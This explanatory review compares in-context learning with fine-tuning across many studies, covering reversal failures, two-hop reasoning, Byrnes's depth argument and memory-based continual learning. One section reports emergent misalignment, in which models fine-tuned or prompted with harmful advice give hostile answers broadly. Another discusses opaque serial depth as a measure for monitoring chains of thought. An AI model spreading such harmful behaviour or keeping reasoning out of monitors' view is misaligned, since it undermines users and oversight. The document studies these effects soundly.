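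The model never computes or stores any of these matrices. Working out ΔW would require the value of a, and a model reading a context computes only a + δ. Dherin and colleagues state that the weight change belongs to a different calculation, which would give the same output but which the hardware does not perform. In a real transformer, some information bypasses the feed-forward layer, so the equivalent calculation also needs an added vector in each layer. Dherin and colleagues tested this full version on a ten-layer transformer, and the outputs of the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

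The theorem is so general that it can't explain why in-context learning works. It holds for any context, including one that makes the answer worse, and for an untrained network with random weights. It also holds if another kind of layer, such as a recurrent one, replaces attention.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the effect of a growing context as gradient descent. Each additional token changes the equivalent weights a little, and each change is a gradient step on some loss. But as they point out, this is true of any sequence of additive changes. Suppose a number w goes from 0 to 5 and then to 3. With a step size of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss −5w and the second is one on the loss 2w. Anyone can construct such losses for any path once the path is known, so the description doesn't imply that the path leads towards a goal.

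They therefore emphasize what the gradients contain, which is each new token's effect on the attention layer's output. For linear attention with specially chosen weights, the steps add up to a real gradient step on the squared error. They also compared the equivalent weight changes with fine-tuning on the same examples, in a small transformer trained on regression. Both reduced the error similarly and changed the weights in similar directions. This is better evidence of a link with gradient descent than the theorem, but it comes from the same kind of artificial task as most of the other positive results.

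A single fixed change to a model's weights can sometimes approximate the effect of a context. In a one-layer transformer, Dherin and colleagues fitted one matrix to the weight changes required by up to 100 different query tokens. The more tokens they used, the better the matrix worked on new tokens.

### Equivalence and sameness of kind

Different procedures can give the same answer. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a gradient step of 0.2, the least-squares formula and a Bayesian choice between two rules all give 6 for the input 3. If the examples are instead (1, 2) and (3, 6), the gradient step gives 12 for that input, while the other two methods still give 6. To show that a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers need to show that its answers match the algorithm's across many prompts and that its intermediate steps match too. Von Oswald and colleagues' single layer meets this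 standard, but no large language model in the studies described here does.

If a language model did run gradient descent in its activations, that process would still differ from its training. The model would reduce the error of a small inner model on the examples in one prompt, without a backward pass and without changing its own weights, which produce the inner model.

The concern about mesa-optimisation is that an inner optimiser could have its own objective, so it matters whether a network runs gradient descent or can only be described as if it did. A network that reduces squared error step by step on the examples it receives is an optimiser in a minimal sense, and von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers this way. If gradient descent is only a description, the loss in it is not the network's objective, because a mathematician can write down such a loss afterwards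 for any sequence of changes.

The equivalence does show that we can't tell from a model's output on a single token whether new information reached it through the context or the weights. Any difference in kind between the two must lie in how the model acquires the information, which other inputs the information affects, and how long it lasts.

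## What each kind of learning generalises to from the same data

A model with the sentence "The office manager is Ilse Varga" in its prompt can usually say what job Ilse Varga holds. If it also knows where Varga was born, it can usually name the office manager's birthplace. A model that has learned the sentence through fine-tuning often can't answer such questions, even though it can repeat the fact. On other kinds of test, fine-tuning generalises as well as in-context learning or better.

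### Conditions for a fair comparison

Researchers have compared fine-tuning and in-context learning many times and reached opposite conclusions. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement to how earlier experiments were set up. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning gave the two methods different numbers of examples, or compared models of different sizes. Some that favoured in-context learning stopped fine-tuning after one to five passes through the data. In Ghosh and colleagues' own experiments, Llama-3 models did best after a median of 37 passes.

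The content also has to be new to the model, because otherwise a correct answer may come from pretraining. Researchers therefore use invented people, nonsense words or artificial languages.

Finally, the two methods need to be compared on the same measure, and loss is a poor one because either method can raise or lower it on every string, grammatical or not. Suppose a fine-tuned model has losses of 1.0 and 1.2 on two grammatical strings, and 1.1 and 1.5 on two ungrammatical ones. With examples in its prompt instead, the original model has losses of 2.0 and 2.1 on the grammatical strings, and 2.4 and 2.6 on the ungrammatical ones. The fine-tuned model has lower losses, but if we pair each grammatical string with each ungrammatical one, it gives the lower loss to the grammatical string in only three of the four pairs, while the prompted model does so in all four. Ghosh and colleagues score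 models by this proportion, known as the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of fine-tuning comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For some celebrities the name always came first, and for others the description did. They then asked for the missing half in both directions, with these results for the largest model:

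| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because an answer had to match the whole description exactly. For reversed questions, the probability of the right name was no higher than that of a random name from the training data. Larger models, more paraphrases and a dataset of 40,000 documents made no difference. Neither did adding other facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible. But when the prompt contained the statement and three demonstrations of the task, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it correctly 97% to 100% of the time.

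GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals.

The loss may explain the reversal curse. For a sentence that starts with the name, the loss includes −log P(description | name) but not −log P(name | description), so nothing in the gradient directly pushes the weights towards producing the name from the description. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" for this reason. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer, training on forward facts alone leaves the weights that would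 store the reverse facts at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than any other. In a prompt, by contrast, attention can carry the name into the vectors of the description that follows it. When a later question mentions the description, attention can match it to those vectors and retrieve the name.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by changing what the model had to predict. Models given ordinary next-token training still scored close to 0% on reversed facts in four benchmarks. The researchers then trained models to fill in hidden parts of each sentence, so that the models sometimes had to predict the name. On the celebrity facts, accuracy rose to 86.4% for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and to 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B, an ordinary left-to-right model. When they hid other words but never the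 name, accuracy fell back to 0%.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the improved models probably stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries. The models' activations for the two stayed far apart, and a simple classifier could not find a consistent step from one to the other, though this test would have missed a more complicated link.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

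In Berglund and colleagues' in-context test, the model only had to search a short prompt. Lampinen and colleagues made a more even comparison by putting the whole training set in the prompt. For the largest datasets, which repeated many facts, they used an eighth of the documents because longer prompts caused interference. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They fine-tuned one copy on the data and gave another the data in its prompt, then checked which of several answers each copy assigned the highest probability.

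On the celebrity facts, the prompted model was nearly perfect, while the fine-tuned model scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had followed a description in training, and those belonged to other celebrities. It had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence, which lowered the training loss but did not help it answer the question.

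Two simpler datasets used nonsense words. In the first, the model learned a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". In-context learning outperformed fine-tuning by a smaller margin here. The second dataset tested syllogisms. Given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model should infer that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because some valid conclusions resemble the sentences they follow from, but in-context learning did much better than fine-tuning.

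The richest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. Its structure came from the real world, but Lampinen and colleagues replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". In-context learning still did better than fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms, but its lead was smaller than on the celebrity facts. Fine-tuning now did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may give "eagles are a type of bird" a higher probability if it was also trained on the fact that eagles have wings. In the hardest test, the training data gave only a category's parent, and the model had to infer everything else. This was difficult for both methods, and in-context learning was hardly better than fine-tuning.

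The advantage of in-context learning also depends on the words in the data and on the model. When nonsense replaced the celebrities' names, in-context accuracy dropped considerably. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the semantic dataset in its prompt than after fine-tuning on it.

Lampinen and colleagues' remedy uses in-context learning to improve the training data. They prompt a language model to write out what follows from each sentence, including rephrasings and reversals. They also put the whole dataset in the prompt and ask the model to link each document to the others. Then they fine-tune on the original data together with these inferences. For reversals, this adds the missing prediction to the loss. On the celebrity facts, fine-tuning on the expanded data did about as well as in-context learning, and on the semantic dataset it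 often did better. The extra computation adds no new evidence about the invented world, but it makes explicit what the documents already implied. After fine-tuning, the model no longer needs the documents in its prompt.

Park and Zhang (2025), in *New News*, found the same gap between fine-tuning and context in the Qwen 2.5 models. They narrowed it by having the model write questions and answers about each news item and then training on them. The news item had to stay out of the context during this training, because the model learned less when the questions came after the news, an effect they call contextual shadowing. This is probably because little error is left to change the weights when the context already makes an answer nearly certain. Lampinen and colleagues suspect a similar cause for their finding that splitting expanded documents into single sentences improved fine-tuning.

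### Learning an artificial language

Ghosh and colleagues studied a different kind of learning, using strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Each rule in these grammars expands a symbol into shorter patterns. One rule, for example, produces either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, up to 1,024 strings with no instructions. They then tested whether the models preferred new strings from the same grammar to strings with a single error.

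Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in most models. With enough strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model had an AUC above 0.99. In-context learning varied much more between models. With up to 32 examples, its average AUC ranged from 0.78 for the Qwen family to 0.59 for Llama-3, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B came close to their fine-tuned versions. In-context learning was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it did worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining, which fits Gemini's trouble with nonsense names.

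The team then changed one to five rules of the grammar and tested the models on strings from the altered languages. The two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original.

These results are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues because the tests require different things. A new string from the same grammar is the kind of text that fine-tuning directly trains the model to predict. A reversed fact has a different form from the training data but follows from it logically, so a model that can see the data may be able to work it out. Strings from an altered grammar don't follow from the training strings, so having the training strings in the prompt gives the model nothing more to reason from. The models also differed. Ghosh and colleagues used models without instruction tuning, none larger than 13 billion weights, and context had less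 of an advantage in the smaller Gemini model that Lampinen and colleagues tested.

Lampinen and colleagues saw signs of both patterns in another experiment, where Gemini had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. In-context learning did better with few examples but barely improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* reports that, on more familiar tasks, fine-tuning often beat in-context learning with as few as 10 to 100 examples. Fine-tuning the model on prompts with examples in them consistently matched or beat the better of the two methods.

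Results on MNLI, a dataset about whether one English sentence follows from another, still disagree with those on artificial grammars. Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MNLI generalised better to different data than in-context learning did, as Mosbach and colleagues had found in 2023. The Ghosh group distrusts this result because models may have seen MNLI in pretraining and it is unclear how much the test data differ from the training data. But artificial grammars have no meaning, so a tie between the two methods there may not carry over to tasks where meaning matters.

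### Rules, examples and internal representations

Even when both methods fit the examples perfectly, they can treat a new case differently. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a task adapted from an earlier paper by Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths. Suppose a blue circle and a red circle are both "dax", a red square is "fep", and the learner has to label a blue square. A rule-based learner uses the simplest rule that fits the examples, which depends on shape alone, and answers "fep". An exemplar-based learner compares the new item with each example and finds a tie, because the blue square shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep.

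Small transformers trained on artificial data followed the rule when they had learned the examples in their weights, but chose the two labels equally often when the examples were in the context. A language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule from context, whereas one with 1 billion hardly did. Chan and colleagues also got a small transformer to follow rules from context by training it on sequences that required them. They suggest that natural language provides similar training, which only larger models can use. They did not test how the language models generalised from their weights, because that would have required controlling the training data and retraining the models.

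Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, examined the internals of models that had learned the same task by each method. Each input was a pair of numbers below 100, and a straight line divided the pairs into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud". Llama3-8B received up to 200 examples of each class, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and reached similar accuracy both ways.

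Their errors differed, though. When learning in context, the model tended to draw the boundary near the line where the two numbers are equal, as if the question were which number is larger. It also extended labels to other pairs that shared a number with an example. When the examples strictly alternated between Baz and Rud, it ignored the numbers and continued the alternation. Fine-tuning was also more accurate for some boundaries than others, but the fine-tuned model had a weaker tendency to compare the two numbers.

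The fine-tuned model's activations had collapsed into two clusters by the middle layers, one for each label. When the examples were in context instead, the activations still reflected the particular numbers. The collapse was weaker with LoRA. The collapse resembles the rule-based behaviour of Chan and colleagues' small transformers, because in both cases the model in effect discards features that don't affect the label. This helps with new cases that follow the same rule, but it hurts if a later question depends on the lost detail. Confavreux and colleagues propose the collapse as a possible reason why fine-tuning sometimes generalises less well, but their evidence is correlational, since they did not test whether preventing the collapse improved generalisation.

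### Combining facts stored in the weights

Many questions require two facts. To say where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to know that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts like these. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models to combine the facts. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts.

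The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and usually answered the combined questions correctly if they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. Writing "Russ is married to Hay" puts the first fact into the context, where the model can use it to look up the second.

The same models could combine facts within a forward pass in other conditions, so the failure is not general. They succeeded without writing out any reasoning when the two facts appeared in one prompt or had appeared in one training document. They could also combine a fine-tuned fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model fine-tuned on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

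Storing the facts in the wrong layers may not fully explain the failure. The model must find Hay early enough in the forward pass for later layers to look up Hay's birthplace. But when Balesni and colleagues trained the first fact into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second into higher ones, accuracy stayed near chance. The first step may also have to produce its result in a form that the second step can use.

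Three papers from 2026 support this idea. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that fine-tuning changes a fact mainly near the output, while the second step of a two-step question reads its input in the middle layers, where the old fact remains. A model taught that a person has moved to a new country can name that country but still answers questions about its capital or language as if the person had not moved. Shi's method writes the new fact in the form that the middle layers read. Models trained this way combined the new facts more often than they combined facts from pretraining, even though the training data contained no examples of multi-step reasoning. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) also traces the problem to a mismatch between the layers that store a fact and those that compute with it, and reduces it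 by bringing their representations closer together. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a somewhat different cause. In its experiments, the lower layers identified the intermediate person correctly, but the upper layers had mainly learned to turn such representations into output and could not reason further with them.

Fine-tuned models can still draw some conclusions from evidence scattered over thousands of documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". No document gave the place's real name, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. Afterwards, the model could often identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In other tasks, models estimated a coin's bias from single flips, or wrote a function's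 definition after seeing only its inputs and outputs.

Fine-tuning beat in-context learning on all five tasks in that study, but the comparison was uneven. Fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples, while prompts contained at most 200. The prompted model was not allowed to reason in writing, and the tasks were chosen to show what fine-tuning could do. However, going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt helped little, so the number of examples may not explain the whole gap.

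Balesni and colleagues' results make the success with City 50337 less surprising. If training leads the model to process "City 50337" as another name for Paris, this one change lowers the loss on every distance at once. The model already learned the facts about French food in pretraining, so it doesn't have to combine two newly learned facts. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested GPT-3 models, which were older, and found that facts from training were consistently less useful than the same facts in the prompt. The gap was wider for the model with 175 billion weights than for the one with 6.7 billion.

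### Learning a procedure by reading about it

Training text contains many descriptions of procedures without examples of their use. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, investigated whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure from its description alone. They generated short Python functions from arithmetic, loops and conditions, gave them made-up names, and trained models in two stages:

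1. The model trains on the source code of 100 functions, mixed with worked examples of running them.
2. It trains on the source code of 100 new functions, with no examples.

In the test, the model has to apply the new functions given their names but not their code. Qwen3-14B gave the right output 37% of the time. Training on either stage alone led to little or no success, so learning to reproduce code is not enough to teach a model to run it. According to Cook and colleagues, the first stage prepares the weights so that an update on source code also changes what the model does when asked to run it. Berglund and colleagues had also included training facts in both orders, but mixed them in with the test facts instead of teaching them first. It is unclear whether this difference in timing explains why their model did not generalise.

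After the first stage, one function's source code was as useful as up to 100 examples of running it. This reduces the total training needed only if the model goes on to learn enough functions to offset the first stage. Models could sometimes compute an answer without writing the intermediate steps, or combine two functions they had learned separately. The models, especially the smaller ones, learned better from code than from English descriptions. They were still less reliable than when they had the code in the prompt.

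A description can also correct a bias in the examples. In one experiment, GPT-4o learned ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When some shifts were much more common in the training examples, the model did worse on the rarer ones. A model trained on the cipher's code was more consistent across shifts, because the code covers every shift equally. Training on both gave the best results.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

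Fine-tuning can also spread a behaviour well beyond the kind of examples used in training. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect, but Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) that this depends heavily on how the prompt presents the examples.

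They gave a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice, about either money or extreme sports, and then asked it other questions. In one version, the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers to users. In another, the same text appeared as documents to consult. On 35 questions unrelated to money or physical risk, the share of misaligned answers was:

| Topic of the harmful advice | Shown as an assistant's answers | Shown as documents |
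|---|---|---|
| Money | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | 31.4% | 1.4% |

Another language model graded the answers, and human raters who did not know which prompt produced each answer confirmed the difference. Asking Gemini to continue the style of the documents about money raised the share from 0% to 68.0% on the full set of 64 questions, some of which concerned money or risk. So the harmful text had a broad effect mainly when the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue.

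That distinction matters less in standard supervised fine-tuning, because the update directly makes the bad advice more probable. But Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune Gemini on the same eight answers, so their figures don't show which method spreads the behaviour further. The in-context effect also varies between models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap between the two presentations, and several other frontier and open models showed none.

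## What a model with fixed weights can learn at inference

A model in use can read hundreds of pages, reason about them in writing, save notes and read the notes later, without changing its weights. In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that this will never be enough to master a subject that is new to the model, however long context windows become. His argument rests on the order of a transformer's computations, so we can check much of it against the architecture.

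### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes sets a high standard for learning. He distinguishes keeping track of information, such as the layout of a codebase, from building knowledge, by which he means new ways of thinking about a subject. His examples of building knowledge include AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself, and a 15-year-old who spends twenty years becoming a world expert in some field. He argues that no system of notes would let the 15-year-old skip those years.

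The argument runs as follows:

1. Learning of this kind changes a brain's or a network's weights many times in sequence, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. A model with fixed weights can only imitate those changes in its activations.
3. Within a forward pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and never back. What layer 7 computes at the 12th token can affect layer 8 at the 72nd token, but not layer 4.
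4. A tower of new concepts, each defined by the ones below it, can need more steps in sequence than the model has layers, so the model can't build it from its context.

To illustrate the second step, Byrnes imagines a transformer that is trained to predict another network's moves as that network learns to play the Atari game Breakout. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes doesn't expect the frozen transformer to keep improving beyond the play it was trained on, although the other network would improve with more training. He accepts that activations can imitate a few learning steps, as in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, where each layer performed the equivalent of roughly one gradient step, but the Breakout network needs millions of steps.

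Some invented numbers illustrate the last two steps. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers. If it needed six layers to work out each new concept from its definition, it could work out a chain of ten concepts in one forward pass, with each concept defined using the previous one. The pass would not have enough layers left to work out an eleventh concept that depended on the tenth.

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, developers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it from a model's training data, then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that the books don't answer, or develop the ideas further. A typical sentence in such a book relates one unfamiliar concept to another, and the model has a single forward pass to make sense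 of it before writing its first word.

Nobody has run that experiment, but Byrnes offers indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, which would make sense if models can only use concepts well once those concepts are in the weights. Models also tend to struggle in unusual private codebases. Both observations have other explanations. More data would be worth buying even if it only supplied facts, and a model can struggle in a private codebase simply because it fails to find the right file.

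### Written reasoning and serial depth

A model can spread its reasoning over many forward passes. Current models usually write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that precedes the answer. Each token they write depends on the top layer's output and enters the bottom layer at the next step, so information from late layers gets back to early ones. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore perform up to L × T layer computations in sequence, or 610,000 for 61 layers and 10,000 tokens.

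However, the lower layers receive the upper layers' earlier results only through the tokens the model has written, and each token carries little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits, while the vector used to make that choice in the largest K2-Horizon model has 6,144 numbers, or 98,304 bits at two bytes each. When the model processes later tokens, its upper layers can also access earlier upper-layer results through the key-value cache.

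A model therefore needs many tokens to imitate gradient training in writing. Suppose it trains a tiny inner network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each. At 17 bits per token, writing those weights down once takes at least 941 tokens. Writing them out in full after each of a thousand updates would take about 941,000 tokens and nearly fill a million-token context window. Recording only the changes could take fewer tokens, but real networks have billions of weights.

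In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) introduced a measure of serial steps called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read, such as its chain of thought. The three Google DeepMind researchers were interested in oversight, because a long enough train of thought has to show up in the text, where a monitor can see it. For the same reason, a transformer that builds new ideas through a long series of steps has to write some of them down.

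The measure counts elementary operations, and each layer needs many of them in sequence, so the figures are far larger than the number of layers. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open Google model, with a text of 256,000 tokens. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses a related measure and reports that depth in open models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Recent progress on long problems therefore probably comes more from written reasoning than from deeper forward passes.

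A different architecture could pass more information from one step to the next. DiffusionGemma, a relative of Gemma 4, produces text by refining it over a series of steps. If people can interpret what passes between steps, its upper bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. If they can't, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the ordinary model. One reader who found Byrnes's argument convincing asked whether it would still hold for a transformer whose first layer could receive the last layer's activations for the previous token. Such a model would no longer have to fit its results into 17 bits, although its weights would still be the same at every step.

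Complexity theory describes more exactly what written steps add. In one forward pass, a transformer of fixed depth and ordinary numerical precision can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row, A B C D E, and a long list of swaps. Theorists believe, though they haven't proved it, that no circuit of fixed depth can find the final order for lists of every length. A model can find it easily if it writes down the order after every swap. For example, swapping the first and third cups gives C B A D E, and then swapping the third and fourth gives C B D A E.

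With enough written steps, a transformer can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. One fixed set of weights is enough for all these computations if the prompt describes the program, just as a processor runs new software without new wiring. But the proofs use weights chosen by hand. They don't show that pretraining finds such weights, or that anyone could write the prompt. Byrnes accepts that a language model could emulate a computer in this way, and compares doing so to following instructions without understanding them.

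### Whether notes can stand in for changed weights

Byrnes replies that a chain of thought is just more text in the context, no different in kind from the textbooks. Every forward pass starts at the first layer with the same weights, and the model has to make sense of the books and its notes together within that pass. If it couldn't understand eigenvectors in one pass from any textbook, it couldn't do so from a textbook with its own comments added. A student's notes help her because her brain has changed by the time she rereads them. If she had been given the same notes before the course began, she would still have needed weeks to learn the subject.

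The cache keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model doesn't start entirely afresh each time. But the depth limit applies to the cache too. In the example with six layers per concept, the model finishes working out the fifth concept at layer 30, so a new token can use the result only from layer 31 up. To make the concept available to lower layers, the model has to restate it in terms those layers can already handle.

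A model that knew arithmetic but no linear algebra could follow a recipe for checking eigenvectors and record the answer. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the vector (1, 1), the products are 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The result is (3, 3), three times the original vector, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. It is less clear that the recipe would help the model notice when a new problem calls for eigenvectors, which is closer to what Byrnes means by understanding.

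One critic argued that the cache can serve the same purpose as changed weights. Suppose the model writes a good explanation of a matrix. At the full stop, its lower layers can store keys and values that summarize the explanation, and later tokens can attend to them whenever the concept comes up. Dherin and colleagues' equivalence, in which a context acts on a single token like a change to the weights, lends this some support. The limit is how much of an idea the lower layers can take in from a few sentences, not storage, since the cache grows with every token.

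The critic agreed that current models are bad at this and doubted that pretraining alone would teach it. Reinforcement learning might teach it by rewarding a model for explanations that its own lower layers can use, or for noticing that one explanation has failed and trying another. The critic expected this training to be inefficient, but thought that automating AI research might not require as many layers of new concepts as linear algebra does, because models already know the relevant mathematics and computer science from training.

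Byrnes extends his claim to reinforcement learning. He thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of steps of a learning algorithm would produce is to run them and actually change the weights. Some researchers report that transformers trained on the learning histories of other networks learn to do reinforcement learning in context. Byrnes is sceptical, because in the papers he examined he found no model that clearly outperformed the learning histories it was trained on.

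The depth limit is real, and there is a narrow way around it, but neither fact settles whether a good explanation of a new concept can fit into the layers a model has. Byrnes predicts an answer, while his critics base theirs on what they hope future training will achieve.

### Tests with unfamiliar subjects

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) come closest to the linear algebra experiment in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed a series of such models randomly chosen Python functions and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem.

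The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, which contains code, though their performance improved slowly but steadily with scale. Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that the model understood inverse functions.

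This fits Byrnes's prediction but is a weak test of it. The model's page on Hugging Face, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, lists a context window of 2,048 tokens, which is too short to hold a textbook chapter. The prompts contained examples but no course in programming. The model is also small by current standards, and its later training taught it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, not to reason at length. Its training data also accidentally included some text from after its cutoff date, so it knows some things about the modern world, such as the United Nations.

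In 2024, longer context windows allowed researchers to put hundreds or thousands of worked examples into one prompt. They called this many-shot prompting, and on many tasks the results kept improving well past the number of examples that GPT-3's window could hold. The same year, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and about 400 translated sentences. Gemini translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues later found, in their own experiments with Kalamang, that almost all the benefit of a grammar book came from its translated example sentences and very little from its explanations of the grammar.

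In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested learning from explanations on a larger scale. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining. Some were invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents. Others altered real definitions or events, so a model had to follow the context even where it contradicted what the model had learned before. In the 1,899 tasks, models had to decide cases under the invented laws, operate unfamiliar equipment from its manual or find a scientific law in experimental data.

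Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a check without the contexts, the success rate was below 1%, so the models did learn something from what they read. They did worst on tasks that required discovering a pattern in data or working within a complex simulated environment, solving 11.8% on average. Dou and colleagues report that many failures came from ignoring information in the context. The average input was about 10,400 tokens and the longest was 65,000, so length alone can't explain the low scores.

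The scoring makes these results look worse than they otherwise might. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* explains that a task counts as solved only if the answer passes every criterion. Each task has about 17 criteria. A model with a 92% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, would solve 0.92¹⁷, or 24%, of the tasks, about the same as GPT-5.1. So the scores are compatible with a model that learned most of a context but missed a detail. GPT-5.1 is also about a year old. Even so, a learner who has understood a set of rules should be able to apply all of them, and these models usually didn't.

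### Notes and experience

A model can keep what it learned in one context window by writing notes for the next. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts and good notes could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories, such as the language a company prefers, that stay in its context. It would also write more detailed documentation that it can look up on disk.

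The essay estimates how long this could last. If a task needs 500,000 tokens of a million-token window, the other 500,000 are free for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer might have released a better model, which could compress the old memories and continue the process. The essay concedes that only new models would bring gains in general intelligence. Byrnes would say the scheme leaves out the hard part, because it passes on information but leaves new understanding to the next round of training.

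Writing useful notes is hard for a model. It has to work out which of the things it knows came from the current context, and guess what a fresh copy without that context will need to be told. Models also bring up old notes where they don't belong, a habit the essay reports in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. It proposes to train the skill directly with reinforcement learning:

1. The model finishes a task and writes its notes.
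2. Fresh copies attempt further tasks with those notes. Most of the tasks are similar to the first, and some are quite different, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note.
3. The reward depends on the scores of all the copies, minus a penalty for the length of the memories.

The essay's author had not tried this. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a similar, working method. One agent sets challenges about a new context, another tries to solve them, and the system distils the results into a short file of written skills. The file then goes into the prompt of a model whose weights stay fixed.

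Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared several kinds of memory on sequences of related problems. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic names. Some product groups list prices in cents and others in dollars, so an agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong. Each system also faced the same problems with its memory wiped between them, which gives a measure of learning:

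gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system's gain from memory is the improvement in its score divided by the largest improvement possible. For example, a system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, had an average gain of 25.4% over six kinds of problem. When the same model kept a notepad instead, its gain fell to 18.2%. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. In three of the six kinds of problem, including work on a shared codebase, even the best system hardly learned.

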